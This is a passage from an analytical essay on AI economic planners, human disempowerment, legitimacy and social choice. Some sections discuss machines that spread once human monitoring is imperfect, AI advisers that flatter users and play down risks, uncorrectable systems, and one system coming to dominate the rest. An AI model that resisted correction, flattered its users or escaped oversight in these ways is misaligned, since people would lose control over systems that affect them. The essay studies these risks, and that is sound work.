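Doubling the computing power halves the first cost but doesn't change the second. For an expert who earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 2, verifying a piece of software costs $50 if errors show up within an hour. Verifying an investment costs $100,000 if a bad one takes 2,000 hours to show, because the formula counts the whole period in which an error could go unnoticed. A better expert doesn't always lower the cost, since one with twice the experience who charges three times as much makes verification 50 per cent more expensive.

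Firms automate a task when that is cheaper than paying people. As computing gets cheaper, they can automate more tasks whose results they can't afford to check. Catalini and colleagues use the term *measurability gap* for the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can verify. They expect firms to use AI for tasks in that gap anyway, because a firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk.

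The number of people who can check AI's work may also shrink. Experts learn through routine work, which AI takes over first. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated where firms used AI to replace people, while employment held steady or grew where AI assisted them. It is too early to tell whether hiring fewer junior workers will lead to a shortage of experts. Firms could use AI to check AI, but systems that share blind spots will miss the same errors.

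The model assumes that the supply of human time is fixed and that machine work can't fully replace human judgement. Increasing either machine work or judgement alone therefore brings smaller and smaller gains. If the two count equally, a hundredfold increase in measurable work with no extra judgement raises effective labour only tenfold.

Catalini and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that AI work contributes to production only if people have the means to verify it, and that the rest consumes resources and adds hidden risk. They warn of a "Hollow Economy", in which recorded output soars while people get little of what they wanted. But people rely on plenty of work that nobody has checked, and most of it is fine. If unverified AI work were right nine times out of ten, the economy could be very productive, though nobody would know which tenth was wrong. People could therefore lose oversight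 of an economy that still served them fairly well.

### Selection among machines

Competition could also change which AI systems exist. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, modelled an economy in which machines make consumer goods and new machines. Every new machine inherits its maker's software, which determines how many copies it makes before it turns to consumer goods. In the efficient economy, each machine makes exactly one replacement. People in the model control the electricity, so they can unplug any machine.

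If buyers can read the software perfectly, the efficient economy can be stable. A machine that makes extra copies has a low resale value, so firms give it less electricity and its line dies out. But if buyers' count of the copies is slightly inaccurate, machines that make a few too many will spread. Ely and Szentes proved that in this case, the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

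Some figures show how this works. Suppose the count can be wrong by up to 10 percentage points either way, with the chance of an error falling steadily to zero at those limits. A machine that makes 1 per cent too many copies then produces a suspicious reading only 0.5 per cent of the time. Even if buyers scrap all the copies whenever that happens, its line still grows:

1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005

The line grows by about half a per cent per generation, so it doubles in roughly 140 generations. If the count were ten times as accurate, even the fastest-growing line would need about 14,000 generations to double. The theorem describes where the process ends, but better monitoring could delay that end for a very long time.

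The result also depends on the kind of error, because the proof excludes cases where every error up to the limit is equally likely. In those cases, buyers would catch the same machine 5 per cent of the time and its line would shrink. People in the model also can't rewrite the software, which real developers do constantly.

### Would owners and voters keep their power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit's paper, argues that people would still own the machines. If AI earns no wages, all the income from its work goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If it does earn wages, governments can tax them. Competition doesn't force anyone to give AI property of its own, because an owner can let it run a business unsupervised and still keep the profit. The response therefore expects power to end up with a small number of people. Its author guesses that a world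 in which AI does what its developers intend but all humans lose power is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good reply to the claim that everybody would lose power, but most people would lose it either way. Ownership may also bring less control than it seems to. Fortune's commentary *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (2026) discusses handing AI one of owners' main powers, the vote. A shareholder whose AI votes for her still receives her dividends, but she may not know how it voted. Kulveit and colleagues also mention England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

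Voters could pass laws to protect their influence while elections still matter. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a legal form for AI-run companies with human owners. It notes that the profits from automation have to go to someone, and says that protection against some kinds of disempowerment will have to come from politics.

AI might make people better at politics. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that honest AI advisers would warn leaders that they were about to lose control, and that only a few dozen people in the leading governments and companies would need to agree on what to do. Kulveit (*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, 2025) doubts that giving everyone a personal AI adviser would be enough, because companies and states would have advisers with far more computing power. At present, a person can sometimes outwit a large company because the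 company also relies on human brains. A cheap personal assistant could not outwit the best system a company could buy. A company's AI systems can also follow one strategy, while personal advisers serve millions of people who want different things.

Both may be right, because they are mostly talking about different people. Good advisers could keep presidents and chief executives in power while everyone else's influence declined. Kulveit still expects personal advisers to help a little, but thinks people would also need a state committed to strengthening its citizens. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* goes further and argues that people could permanently lose power even with honest advisers and AI systems they know how to shut down.

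AI advisers also have to attract customers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the strongest version it can of the view it opposes, in which people increasingly choose AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term risks, even though honest systems remain on sale.

Competition could instead favour AI that people can correct, since a buyer would rather not be stuck with a system that won't change. Buyers would have to be able to recognise a correctable system, as they can in the transparent version of Ely and Szentes's economy. They would also have to pay for any harm done by an uncorrectable one. Catalini and colleagues would make firms liable for that harm. A haulage company that had to insure its AI might then pay more to run an uncorrectable system, and could no longer undercut rivals whose systems can be corrected. Even so, the company would want its own managers to be able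 to correct the system so that it makes more money, which may not help anyone outside the company.

### One planner or many

Asimov's regional Machines all follow the First Law, so Calvin can explain a layoff in Tientsin and a delay in Mexico by the same purpose. In the gradual scenario, the AI systems share no purpose that would explain the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues say the whole economy can drift away from human interests even while each system does what its owner specified. Byerley knew which Machines to question and what they were for, but an official in the gradual scenario could inspect a thousand systems, find nothing wrong, and still not know how to change the result.

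A single planner could avoid some of this. It would have no rivals to undercut it, so it could pay the extra $5 to keep human planners in work if its objective gave any weight to doing so. It could also count the pollution that separate firms ignore. But if its objective were wrong, the mistake would affect everyone, and people would have no other system to compare it with or switch to. Having many systems limits the damage only if they differ. If most firms used the same few models, they would tend to make the same mistakes at the same time.

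Trying to create a single planner could be dangerous in itself. Hendrycks and colleagues considered a proposal for the United States to gain a monopoly on power by building superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) in one government project. They concluded that China would not wait to see whether the project worked, and might sabotage or attack it. A planner that one country built to run the world's economy would probably alarm other countries just as much. Asimov avoids this difficulty by having his Machines serve a world federation.

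Having many separate systems therefore seems safer at first, while people can still switch one off and use another. That advantage fades as the systems come to depend on one another, and there may not always be many of them. Growiec and Prettner point out that a company can copy its best software onto all the hardware it controls, so a small lead in intelligence could grow until one system dominated the rest. They expect people to fare badly even if rival systems stay in balance. If one system did come to dominate, it would plan the whole world economy with an objective that somebody had written for a much smaller job.

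## The case that good results would not justify giving up control

Some people would refuse to be governed by a machine planner even if it set taxes well and made everyone richer than they would have been under ministers and markets. Parson points out that critics of socialist planning always had two arguments. The first was that planners weren't competent to run an economy, a problem that better technology might solve. The second was that a state can't control production without taking away freedoms that belong to its citizens. Better computers can't answer the second argument, because it never depended on how badly planners did their job.

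### A kind master

The Romans didn't count a slave as free even if an indulgent master let him do as he liked all day, because he could do so only as long as his master was willing. The philosopher Philip Pettit has built a modern theory on this idea, which he calls freedom as *non-domination*. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains that one person dominates another if he has the power to interfere in her choices more or less at will, even if he never uses it. He gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics. Although the employer lets her say what she likes at election time, she does so only with his permission.

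Interference in this sense includes attaching a cost to an option, so a planner that taxes fertiliser at $20 a tonne interferes with every farm that buys it. A parliament that set the same tax would interfere just as much, but on Pettit's theory it can leave farmers free because they can challenge the tax and help to vote out the people responsible. Farmers have no such control over the planner, so its tax leaves them less free even if it is set at exactly the right level. Under either tax, the farmers pay the same amount and the river is equally clean. People who believe in negative liberty, the view that freedom only means that nobody gets in your way, will see no difference between the two.

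*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's theory to machines much more intelligent than people. It starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if we're lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow argues that a pet is still in its owner's power, even if the owner is kind and gives it the run of the house. In his view, power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must justify what they do and people who aren't convinced must be able to stop them, as a last resort by overthrowing them. A planner could consult everyone and consider their views carefully, but people could do nothing if it stopped.

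The machine's builders might try to make it incapable of wanting to act against people's interests. Sparrow admits that this case tests the limits of republican ideas about liberty. He doubts that people could impose such a restriction on a superintelligence, and warns that locking in the machine's motives would also lock in any mistake in its idea of people's interests. He also wonders whether a machine with such restricted desires would count as an agent.

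That doubt points to a gap in the argument, because Pettit holds that only an agent aware of its power can dominate anyone. The mine planner that adds last week's shortfall to next week's order probably isn't aware of anything. Pettit's theory would then give us grounds to object to a planner with a mind, but not to a mindless one that had the same effects. Its supporters could reply that the people who installed the mindless planner are the ones dominating others. But if the installers can't change it either, or died long ago, it's hard to say who is dominating whom.

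Niko Kolodny, the philosopher Pettit is answering, accepts that being subject to an "alien power" may be objectionable, but thinks being ranked beneath another person is more obviously wrong. He calls such ranking *subordination* and says it can arise only between individual human beings. A machine could therefore not subordinate anyone, and replacing bosses and ministers with a planner might even reduce the number of people who stand above others. Someone who hates having a superior may then have less reason to fear a planner than someone who hates depending on anyone's will.

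People don't need perfect protection to be free in Pettit's sense. His rough standard is the *eyeball test*: they should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence, and to try to please the machine as dogs try to please their owners. A planner that adjusted prices for each buyer would give people reason to try to please it. A farmer might hesitate to criticise it in a newspaper because it could raise the price of his fertiliser next month, even if it had never punished anybody for an opinion.

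### Knowing best and having the right to rule

"You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" the philosopher David Estlund asked in *Democratic Authority* (2008). His target was *epistocracy*, or rule by the people who know most. The reasoning he wanted to resist, as Danaher sets it out in *The Threat of Algocracy*, runs roughly like this:

1. Some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produced them, and people should judge political procedures by how well they reach those outcomes.
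2. In any society, some people know better than the rest what those outcomes are.
3. If so, a procedure is more likely to be legitimate when those people make all or most of the decisions.
4. Therefore authority should go to the people who know best.

If whoever knows best should rule, and a machine knows better than anyone, then the machine should rule. Estlund replies that knowing the right answer doesn't justify having power over others, because people who exercise such power must be able to justify it in terms that those others can understand and reasonably accept.

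He also distinguishes legitimacy from authority, in definitions that Enoch quotes in *On Estlund's democratic authority*. A state has legitimacy if the way it makes its commands entitles it to issue and enforce them. It has authority if its commands can create moral duties. A planner could give correct advice about fertiliser and still lack both. Farmers would have good reason to follow that advice, as patients do with a doctor's, but the planner wouldn't be entitled to collect the tax.

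Danaher uses *algocracy* to mean government organised around algorithms that shape and limit what people within it can do. It doesn't require machines to seize power. He compares it to some of Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The system wastes less, and the workers know why it exists, but they can't find anything without it. Danaher fears that people will come to rely on algorithms for public decisions in the same way, adopting one useful system after another until nobody can follow how they work together.

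He thinks taxpayers need to know more than that an audit algorithm picks out likely evaders, because the state can force people to comply. Taxpayers needn't understand every calculation, but they should be able to examine and dispute the factors the algorithm uses. Byerley can't even get the steel figures explained.

No ordinary citizen could follow a plan for the whole economy, or most of what governments do now. Lazar (2022) requires only that powerful people and institutions be able to explain their decisions well enough for reasonably competent members of the community to tell whether they are using their power properly. A few thousand determined critics might be able to judge this on everyone's behalf. The Machines fail even this standard, because their own makers cannot check them.

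Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity alone doesn't make a government illegitimate, but can do so by leading to violations of people's rights and of rulers' obligations to them. For example, a judge who hides her reasons leaves the defendant with nothing to appeal against. Volkov argues that algorithms don't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so opponents of algocracy need a new argument. He may be right about algorithms, but a defendant still has a right to an appeal when a machine hears his case, and whoever gave the machine the job is obliged to provide one.

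Even a planner that could explain all its decisions might lack a kind of authority that elected governments have. *Public conception of political authority* holds that a legitimate official acts "in our name" and not just "for us". The official's rules reflect the citizens' own point of view, so the citizens are responsible for them. If a planner closed a town's steelworks for excellent reasons, it might be acting for everyone's benefit, but it wouldn't be acting in their name. People elsewhere in the country couldn't be blamed for what happened to the town, but they couldn't reverse the closure either.

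### People who no longer decide anything

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill imagined an absolute ruler who was wise and good. Such a ruler would have to watch over the whole country and make every important decision, and Mill thought the ruler would end up governing "a mentally passive people". People think hard about public affairs when their thinking might change something. If it can't, most will lose interest in public affairs and eventually the ability to think hard about them.

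Characters in Asimov's story disagree about this. Members of the Society for Humanity hate being "the Machine's office-boy". Madame Szegeczowska, who administers Europe, is more resigned. She describes the quiet centuries of art and philosophy under Roman rule as "a sort of death, but it was restful". Hiram Mackenzie in the North says that able people are as much in demand as ever, because somebody has to find new data and think of the right questions. But if Calvin is right, the Machines already act on the state of the whole world without anyone asking them a question.

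Mill's argument is a prediction about what people would become, so evidence could count for or against it. There is little direct evidence, because no society has lived under a planner that governed well. People would still have plenty to decide as they raised children, chose friends and ran clubs, and many retired people stay lively without being in charge of anything. But making decisions together is a more specific skill, and a town that had never had to choose between a hospital and a road might choose badly if it later had to.

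In late November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," according to Common Dreams. He wanted technology that gives all humans more agency, and said the industry would probably have to change course. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the general argument but noted that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that governments should force it to.

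### Judging a government by its results

Some philosophers disagree with these arguments. Richard Arneson has long argued that nobody has a basic right to a share of power over other people. He thinks power has to benefit those subject to it, so the best political system is the one that produces the best results over time. Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), compares voters to jurors. He thinks that just as a defendant shouldn't have to accept a verdict from jurors who ignored the evidence, citizens shouldn't have to accept laws chosen by voters who know nothing about the subject.

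Brennan is also right that one vote among millions gives a person almost no control, but it doesn't follow that millions of people would lose almost nothing if they all lost their votes. A single worker on strike can't close a factory, yet a union's members would lose much of their bargaining power if they all lost the right to strike.

The case for human control is harder to make to someone who would have starved without the planner. If a machine could prevent a famine, insisting on human control means asking others to starve so that everyone can keep a say. Danaher thinks both results and procedures matter. If only results counted, cruelty to a witness would be acceptable whenever it produced a more accurate verdict. But a government can treat its people with respect, let them take part, and still lead them into disaster, so procedures can't be all that matters either.

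Machines might improve the procedures too. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automated decisions can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and that members of a privileged majority may prefer human officials for that reason. Danaher doesn't fully accept this, because programmers can build their own biases into an algorithm. But he concludes that people have to weigh what they would lose in understanding and participation against possible gains in both fairness and outcomes.

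Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies more directly to Sparrow. He imagines that a friendly superintelligence makes humanity rich, and that people grow so decadent and fearful that they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. The attack goes ahead unless the machine is able to act against human interests, in which case it stops them. Luck prefers the future in which it stops them, even though the machine dominates everyone in that future. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with somebody stopping them when that is right. He adds that anyone who thinks a benevolent superior must be bad for us should also hope that God doesn't exist.

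Luck's example supports giving a machine the power to prevent atrocities, which is much narrower than the power to run the economy. He also compares the machine to a parent, and cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing parents' power over their children would destroy the care and intimacy that children need. But Gheaus wants the least dominating arrangement that still provides these things. A court can take a child away from cruel parents, and the child eventually grows up. No court could free people from a planner that nobody can reverse, and they would never outgrow its power. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

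### Did humanity ever have a say?

When Byerley objects that humanity has lost its say in its own future, Calvin replies, "It never had any, really." Most people do control very little of the economy. A nurse doesn't set her own wage, and a shopkeeper can't stop a supermarket from opening across the road.

*Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (2019) uses this fact against Pettit, arguing that if people are unfree whenever somebody could interfere with them at will, markets have already put most of the world in the position of slaves. Hayek avoided this conclusion by saying that markets don't restrict freedom, because nobody intends their outcomes.

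The article gives examples to show what intention adds. A storm may flood your house, or a neighbour may push a hose into your basement and turn on the tap. The water does the same damage, but only the neighbour has wronged you. It is less clear whether you have been wronged if the house floods because the state didn't raise the taxes to repair a flood barrier.

Being limited by circumstances also differs in practice from being directed by a planner, because a planner can respond to what people do. A drought doesn't change because farmers dig wells, but a planner with a target may counteract their efforts, as when the mine managers cut their deliveries and the planner raised its orders. Almost immediately after saying that humanity never had a say, Calvin adds that no one can stop the Machines, because they will deal with any opponents as they are dealing with the Society. In an ordinary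 market, a rival might also have bankrupted Rama Vrasayana's iodine plant, but it would have had no reason to choose him for his opinions.

Calvin is also wrong about the past. Competition pushed British mill owners towards long working days, since an owner who shortened them alone would lose business to the others. In 1847 Parliament limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. Nobody understood the whole economy, but people could still change a rule, see what happened and change it again if they didn't like the result.

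The same history weakens Hayek's defence of markets. Governments decide who owns what, which imports to admit and whether people who lose their jobs get any help, so someone is partly responsible for many outcomes that seem to be nobody's doing. A better defence of markets is that they give people a choice of whom to deal with. *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013) reports that Pettit approved of Adam Smith's belief that markets could make people less dependent on one another. A worker with ten possible employers needn't be afraid of any of them. Under a single planner, everyone in the world would be like a worker in a town with one employer, who has good reason to be afraid of that employer.

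A planner might make economic life more accountable in one way. Parson observes that it would deliberately control many outcomes that nobody decides now, and might be able to explain them. If a planner can prevent unemployment and doesn't, the unemployed have a definite complaint, but they can't do much with it if no one can overrule the planner.

### Could people vote their control away?

Suppose a country holds a referendum on permanently handing its economy to a planner, and 60 per cent vote yes. After an ordinary vote, the other 40 per cent could try to reverse the result later. Here they can't, and neither can the winners if they change their minds. Mill discussed a similar case in *On Liberty*. He thought the law should refuse to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because the man would be using his freedom to give up all his future freedom. Pettit's theory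 also gives consent a limited role. A person who chose her master still has one, but being able to contest his decisions would make her free.

People do sometimes have good reasons to limit their own control, as governments did when they handed interest rates to central banks. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, but they untied him once the danger had passed.

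A referendum would also bind people who weren't alive to vote in it. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that no constitution or law should last longer than that without renewal. Few countries have followed his advice. Most people can accept old constitutions because they can amend them, and they can repay debts or renegotiate treaties that their grandparents left behind. If their grandparents had voted for an irreversible planner, they would have no such remedy.

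The obvious solution is to let later voters dismiss the planner. How much that right is worth depends on how well people could manage without it. In this invented example, the planner delivers 100 units of welfare a year, and people gradually forget how to run an economy:

| Years since the handover | What people could manage alone | How far the planner could fall before dismissing it would pay |
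| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 15 | 55 | 45 |
| 30 | 30 | 70 |

The law is the same in every row. But at the start, voters would gain by dismissing a planner that fell below 80, while after 30 years they would do better to keep one that had fallen to 40. They would then be like a worker who is free to resign but has nowhere else to earn a living.

People could keep their right to dismiss the planner valuable by continuing to run part of the economy themselves. Suppose this lowers results by 3 units a year but preserves their ability to achieve 75 without the planner. If the planner's results fell to 40, they could dismiss it and gain 35. Keeping in practice is worthwhile if people would otherwise spend more than about one year in twelve under a planner that had fallen that far. Voters who cared only about results, and thought such a failure less likely than that, would keep the 3 units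 and let their ability to run the economy disappear.

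## Whether the greater good can be written down as a goal

Voters need a way to measure welfare to tell that a planner's results have fallen from 100 to 40, and the planner needs one from its first day. Its objective has to include a measure of how well each person is doing and a rule for combining these measures into a single score. Economists call this formula a *social welfare function*. A planner that had one could rank any two futures for the whole economy.

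Markets operate without a written goal for the greater good. Their defenders usually claim only that competitive markets reach a Pareto optimum, a state in which no change could help one person without hurting another. That is a weak standard, since an economy where one family owns nearly everything can meet it. Parson thinks his planner, Max, might not need a social welfare function either if it only corrected prices for pollution and monopoly. But if Max also charged poor buyers less and paid poor sellers more, it would need a rule for deciding whose gains matter more.

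### Choices as a measure of welfare

The easiest measure of welfare to obtain is what people choose. If someone buys a coat rather than something else, she presumably wants it, and getting what she wants presumably makes her better off. Economists call this revealed preference. Parson thinks it gives liberal states a powerful foundation, because it is generally better to assume that people know what is good for them than that somebody else does. But he also thinks this assumption is obviously false in many cases. People take addictive drugs or fail to save for retirement and regret it later, and many companies make their money from such lapses. A planner that counted every purchase as a gain in welfare would count a gambler's last bet as a gain too, and might build more casinos.

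Max could instead act on what people would want on reflection. Parson suggests raising the price of alcohol as an evening goes on, and perhaps putting the extra money towards the drinker's own health care or pension. This would not forbid anyone to drink, but a man at his daughter's wedding may have thought about his fifth drink and still want it. A planner that charged him extra would be imposing its own idea of a good life. Parson accepts that paternalism is a serious risk here.

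His answer is to give everyone a personal AI assistant, Mini-Max. It would ask people about their hopes and regrets, watch what they did, and give Max only the information needed to set prices. It would know far more than a shopping history could show, but it would still have to decide what to believe when people's words and actions conflict. A man who says every January that he wants to exercise, and never does, may be weak-willed, or he may not want to exercise very much. And if Max gives better prices to people in greater need, people have a reason to exaggerate their need to their assistants, just as a mine manager has a reason to understate what his mine can produce.

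### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that even if a planner knew exactly how everyone ranked every possible outcome, no rule for combining those rankings into a single ranking for society could always meet a few basic conditions of fairness and consistency.

The difficulty arises even when three people choose among three ways to spend a budget. Ann ranks the hospital first, then the railway, then the school. Ben ranks them railway, school, hospital, and Cara ranks them school, hospital, railway. Two of the three prefer the hospital to the railway, two prefer the railway to the school, and two prefer the school to the hospital. A planner that followed the majority could not settle on any option, because a majority would always prefer another.

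Arrow asked whether any other method could do better. He set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains in detail. In plain terms:

1. The method works whatever preferences people turn out to have.
2. It always produces a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
3. If everybody prefers one option to another, the ranking puts it higher.
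4. There is nobody whose preferences the ranking always follows.
5. The order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

When there are at least three options and more than one person, no method meets all five conditions. More computing power can't help, because the conditions contradict one another.

A planner could give up one of the conditions. It can drop the first if people's preferences are orderly enough. For example, suppose the only question is how high to set a tax, and everyone has a favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then produces a proper ranking, with the middle voter's favourite on top. But options for a whole economy differ in too many ways to be placed on a single scale, as tax rates can.

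Dropping the fifth condition allows methods that give points for each place in a person's ranking, but voters can manipulate these methods. If someone's favourite is narrowly losing to a rival she considers second best, she can reverse the result by ranking the rival last.

The more promising way out is to use more information than people's rankings of the options. Arrow allowed only rankings because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen, who extended Arrow's framework in 1970, showed that measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't solve the problem if everyone has a separate scale. Suppose one plan scores 10 for Ann and 2 for Ben, while another scores 6 for Ann and 5 for Ben. The first plan wins by 12 to 11. But if Ben's scale is arbitrary, the planner could double his numbers without changing anything about how he feels, and the second plan would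 then win by 16 to 14.

With a common scale, Arrow's five conditions can all hold together. How much a planner must be able to compare depends on the rule it uses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* shows:

| Rule | Best outcome | What the planner must compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | Highest total welfare | The size of one person's gain and another's loss |
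| Maximin | Highest welfare for the worst-off person | Who is worse off than whom |
| Head count | Fewest people below a poverty line | Which side of the line each person is on |

Arrow's theorem rules out deriving a formula for the greater good from people's rankings alone, but a formula is still possible if somebody supplies a way to compare welfare between people. Evidence can't fully settle how to make that comparison. If welfare is a feeling, nobody can directly compare two people's feelings. If it is getting what you want, a planner could score each person's best outcome as 1 and worst as 0, but it would then spend heavily on people with expensive tastes and neglect those who had learned to want little. Income and health are easier to compare, but they are only proxies for welfare.

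### Harsanyi's argument for adding

A planner that can compare people's utilities still has to choose a rule for combining them. The best-known argument for simply adding them comes from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), which starts by using gambles to measure utility. For example, Ann's best possible life might have a utility of 100 and her worst a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between life as a teacher and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best life and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, then life as a teacher has a utility of 70.

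Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed population. It has three conditions:

1. For each person, one gamble is better than another when it has the higher expected utility, meaning the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
2. Judgements about what is better overall follow the same theory.
3. A gamble that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

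Harsanyi proved that what is better overall must then match the sum of individual utilities, on suitably chosen scales.

A planner that refuses to rank policies by adding up people's utilities can choose one that gives everyone worse prospects. Suppose one policy gives Ann and Ben a utility of 45 each. Another gives 100 to the winner of a coin toss and 0 to the loser, so each can expect 50. A planner that subtracts points for inequality may choose the first policy, even though the second is the better prospect for both. Harsanyi would count this as a mistake. But Greaves points out that people who value equality of welfare in itself have a principled reason to reject the third condition. They can reply that under the second policy, one of the two is certain to end up with nothing.

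The third condition is also a problem when people are wrong about the facts. If everyone in a valley favours a dam because they wrongly believe it is safe, a planner with better data on the rock has no good reason to follow them.

A planner using Harsanyi's theorem still has to compare people, because the theorem doesn't fix the scale of each person's utilities. The planner could double all of Ben's utilities and still satisfy the three conditions.

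Critics led by Sen and John Weymark doubt that these utilities measure well-being. Ann's 70 for teaching might reflect how good a teacher's life would be for her, or only how much she dislikes risk. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection". Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi was entitled to choose one. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) offer a formal answer. They start with a separate utilitarian ranking, which orders risk-free outcomes by the sum of people's well-being, and prove that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must judge outcomes by a weighted version of that sum.

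Greaves's reply may satisfy a philosopher, but if the meaning of well-being is partly a matter of choice, the people who build a planner have the awkward responsibility of making that choice. Their decision may move money between cautious people and bold ones.

### Parson's four parameters

Parson thinks people could specify most of Max's objective with four numbers. He assumes that the personal assistants have already measured individual welfare and that Max basically adds the measures up.

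The first number is aversion to inequality. Suppose one policy gives two people incomes of 100 and 20, and another gives them 60 and 40. A planner could add up the incomes, or it could add up their logarithms, which makes a doubling of income count equally for rich and poor:

| | Incomes of 100 and 20 | Incomes of 60 and 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of incomes | 120 | 100 |
| Sum of logarithms | 7.60 | 7.78 |

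The first policy wins by the sum and loses by the logarithms. Economists often put both rules into one formula, in which an income of y counts as

y^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

When η (eta) is 0, this is the plain sum, and as η approaches 1, it ranks policies the same way the logarithm does. In this example, the top-ranked policy changes when η is about 0.7, so two people who both care about equality could still disagree about which policy is better.

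The second number is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit or loss counts for each year of delay. Suppose pollution will do 1,000 billion dollars of damage a century from now. At 1 per cent a year, that damage counts as about 370 billion today. At 4 per cent, it counts as about 20 billion. A planner would therefore spend 100 billion now to prevent the damage if the rate were below about 2.3 per cent, but not if it were higher.

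The third is aversion to risk. Suppose one policy gives everyone an income of 50, while another gives everyone either 100 or 10 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher average, 55, but if welfare is measured by the logarithm of income, it is worth only as much as a guaranteed income of about 32. Here Parson's scheme can conflict with Harsanyi's. If every citizen wanted to take the gamble but Max had its own, more cautious setting, it would reject the gamble against everyone's wishes.

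The last is the weight of non-economic goods, such as a clean environment, relative to material consumption. Suppose a factory adds 10 units of consumption and removes 4 units of clean air. The factory is worth building if clean air counts double (10 − 8 = 2) but not if clean air counts triple (10 − 12 = −2). Parson expects this weight to have the largest effect on how large the economy becomes, because production may always need some materials and energy.

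He thinks the four numbers are simple enough for a legislature or a jury of citizens to debate. Their effects are less simple. For example, raising the discount rate from 1 to 4 per cent reduces the weight given to people living a century from now almost twentyfold.

The list also omits population. A planner's decisions about housing, work and child care would affect how many people are born. If outcomes are ranked by total welfare, a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each are better than 10 billion with 80 each. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion. One remedy is to subtract a critical level from each person's welfare before adding up the total. If that level is 5, the larger population scores −4 trillion and the smaller one 750 billion. Somebody would have to choose the level, so Max would need at least a fifth number.

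### When the objective leaves something out

No set of weights can protect something the objective leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to such things. People in the model value several things and always want more of each, but limited resources force them to choose. These people give a machine an objective that covers only some of the things they value, and the machine keeps changing the world to score higher.

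Suppose people value output, free time and clean rivers, and have 100 units of resources to divide among them. Welfare is the sum of the three square roots, so each extra unit of something adds less than the one before. The planner's objective mentions only output, and it takes resources equally from the other two:

| Output | Free time | Clean rivers | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 45 | 45 | 16.6 |
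| 34 | 33 | 33 | 17.3 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 16.7 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The planner improves people's lives at first, because they were short of goods. Anyone reviewing its record at the second row would be pleased. It then does steadily more harm, though its score rises in every row.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the process settles, everything the objective omits ends at its minimum. If any free time were left, for example, the planner could turn a little of it into output and score higher, so the process wouldn't have settled.

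The minimum level of welfare may be tolerable. In the table, it never falls below 10. A second theorem gives two conditions under which welfare falls below any given level. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which is typical when each good matters less the more of it people have. Second, at least one thing left out of the goal must be able to get bad enough. A shortage of drinkable water would meet this condition, though a shortage of parks might not.

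The model also assumes that giving up some of one thing always frees resources for another, which isn't true of everything people value. For example, as long as a planner needed human workers, it would keep them healthy even if health weren't part of its objective, because sick workers produce less.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined is for the machine to keep everything outside its objective at its present level, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. But the machine would have to know what to leave alone, and people can't give it a complete list because they won't think of everything.

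The other remedy is for people to keep revising the objective. Each revision should cover whatever would then add most to welfare for the resources used. In the table, people would ask for output at first and switch to free time and rivers after the second row. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this produces steady improvement if the machine doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too fast for people to respond. If it might waste resources, the only choice that is safe even in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies works best. At each step the machine trades only between the most and least valuable things and leaves the rest alone, and it eventually reaches the best possible state.

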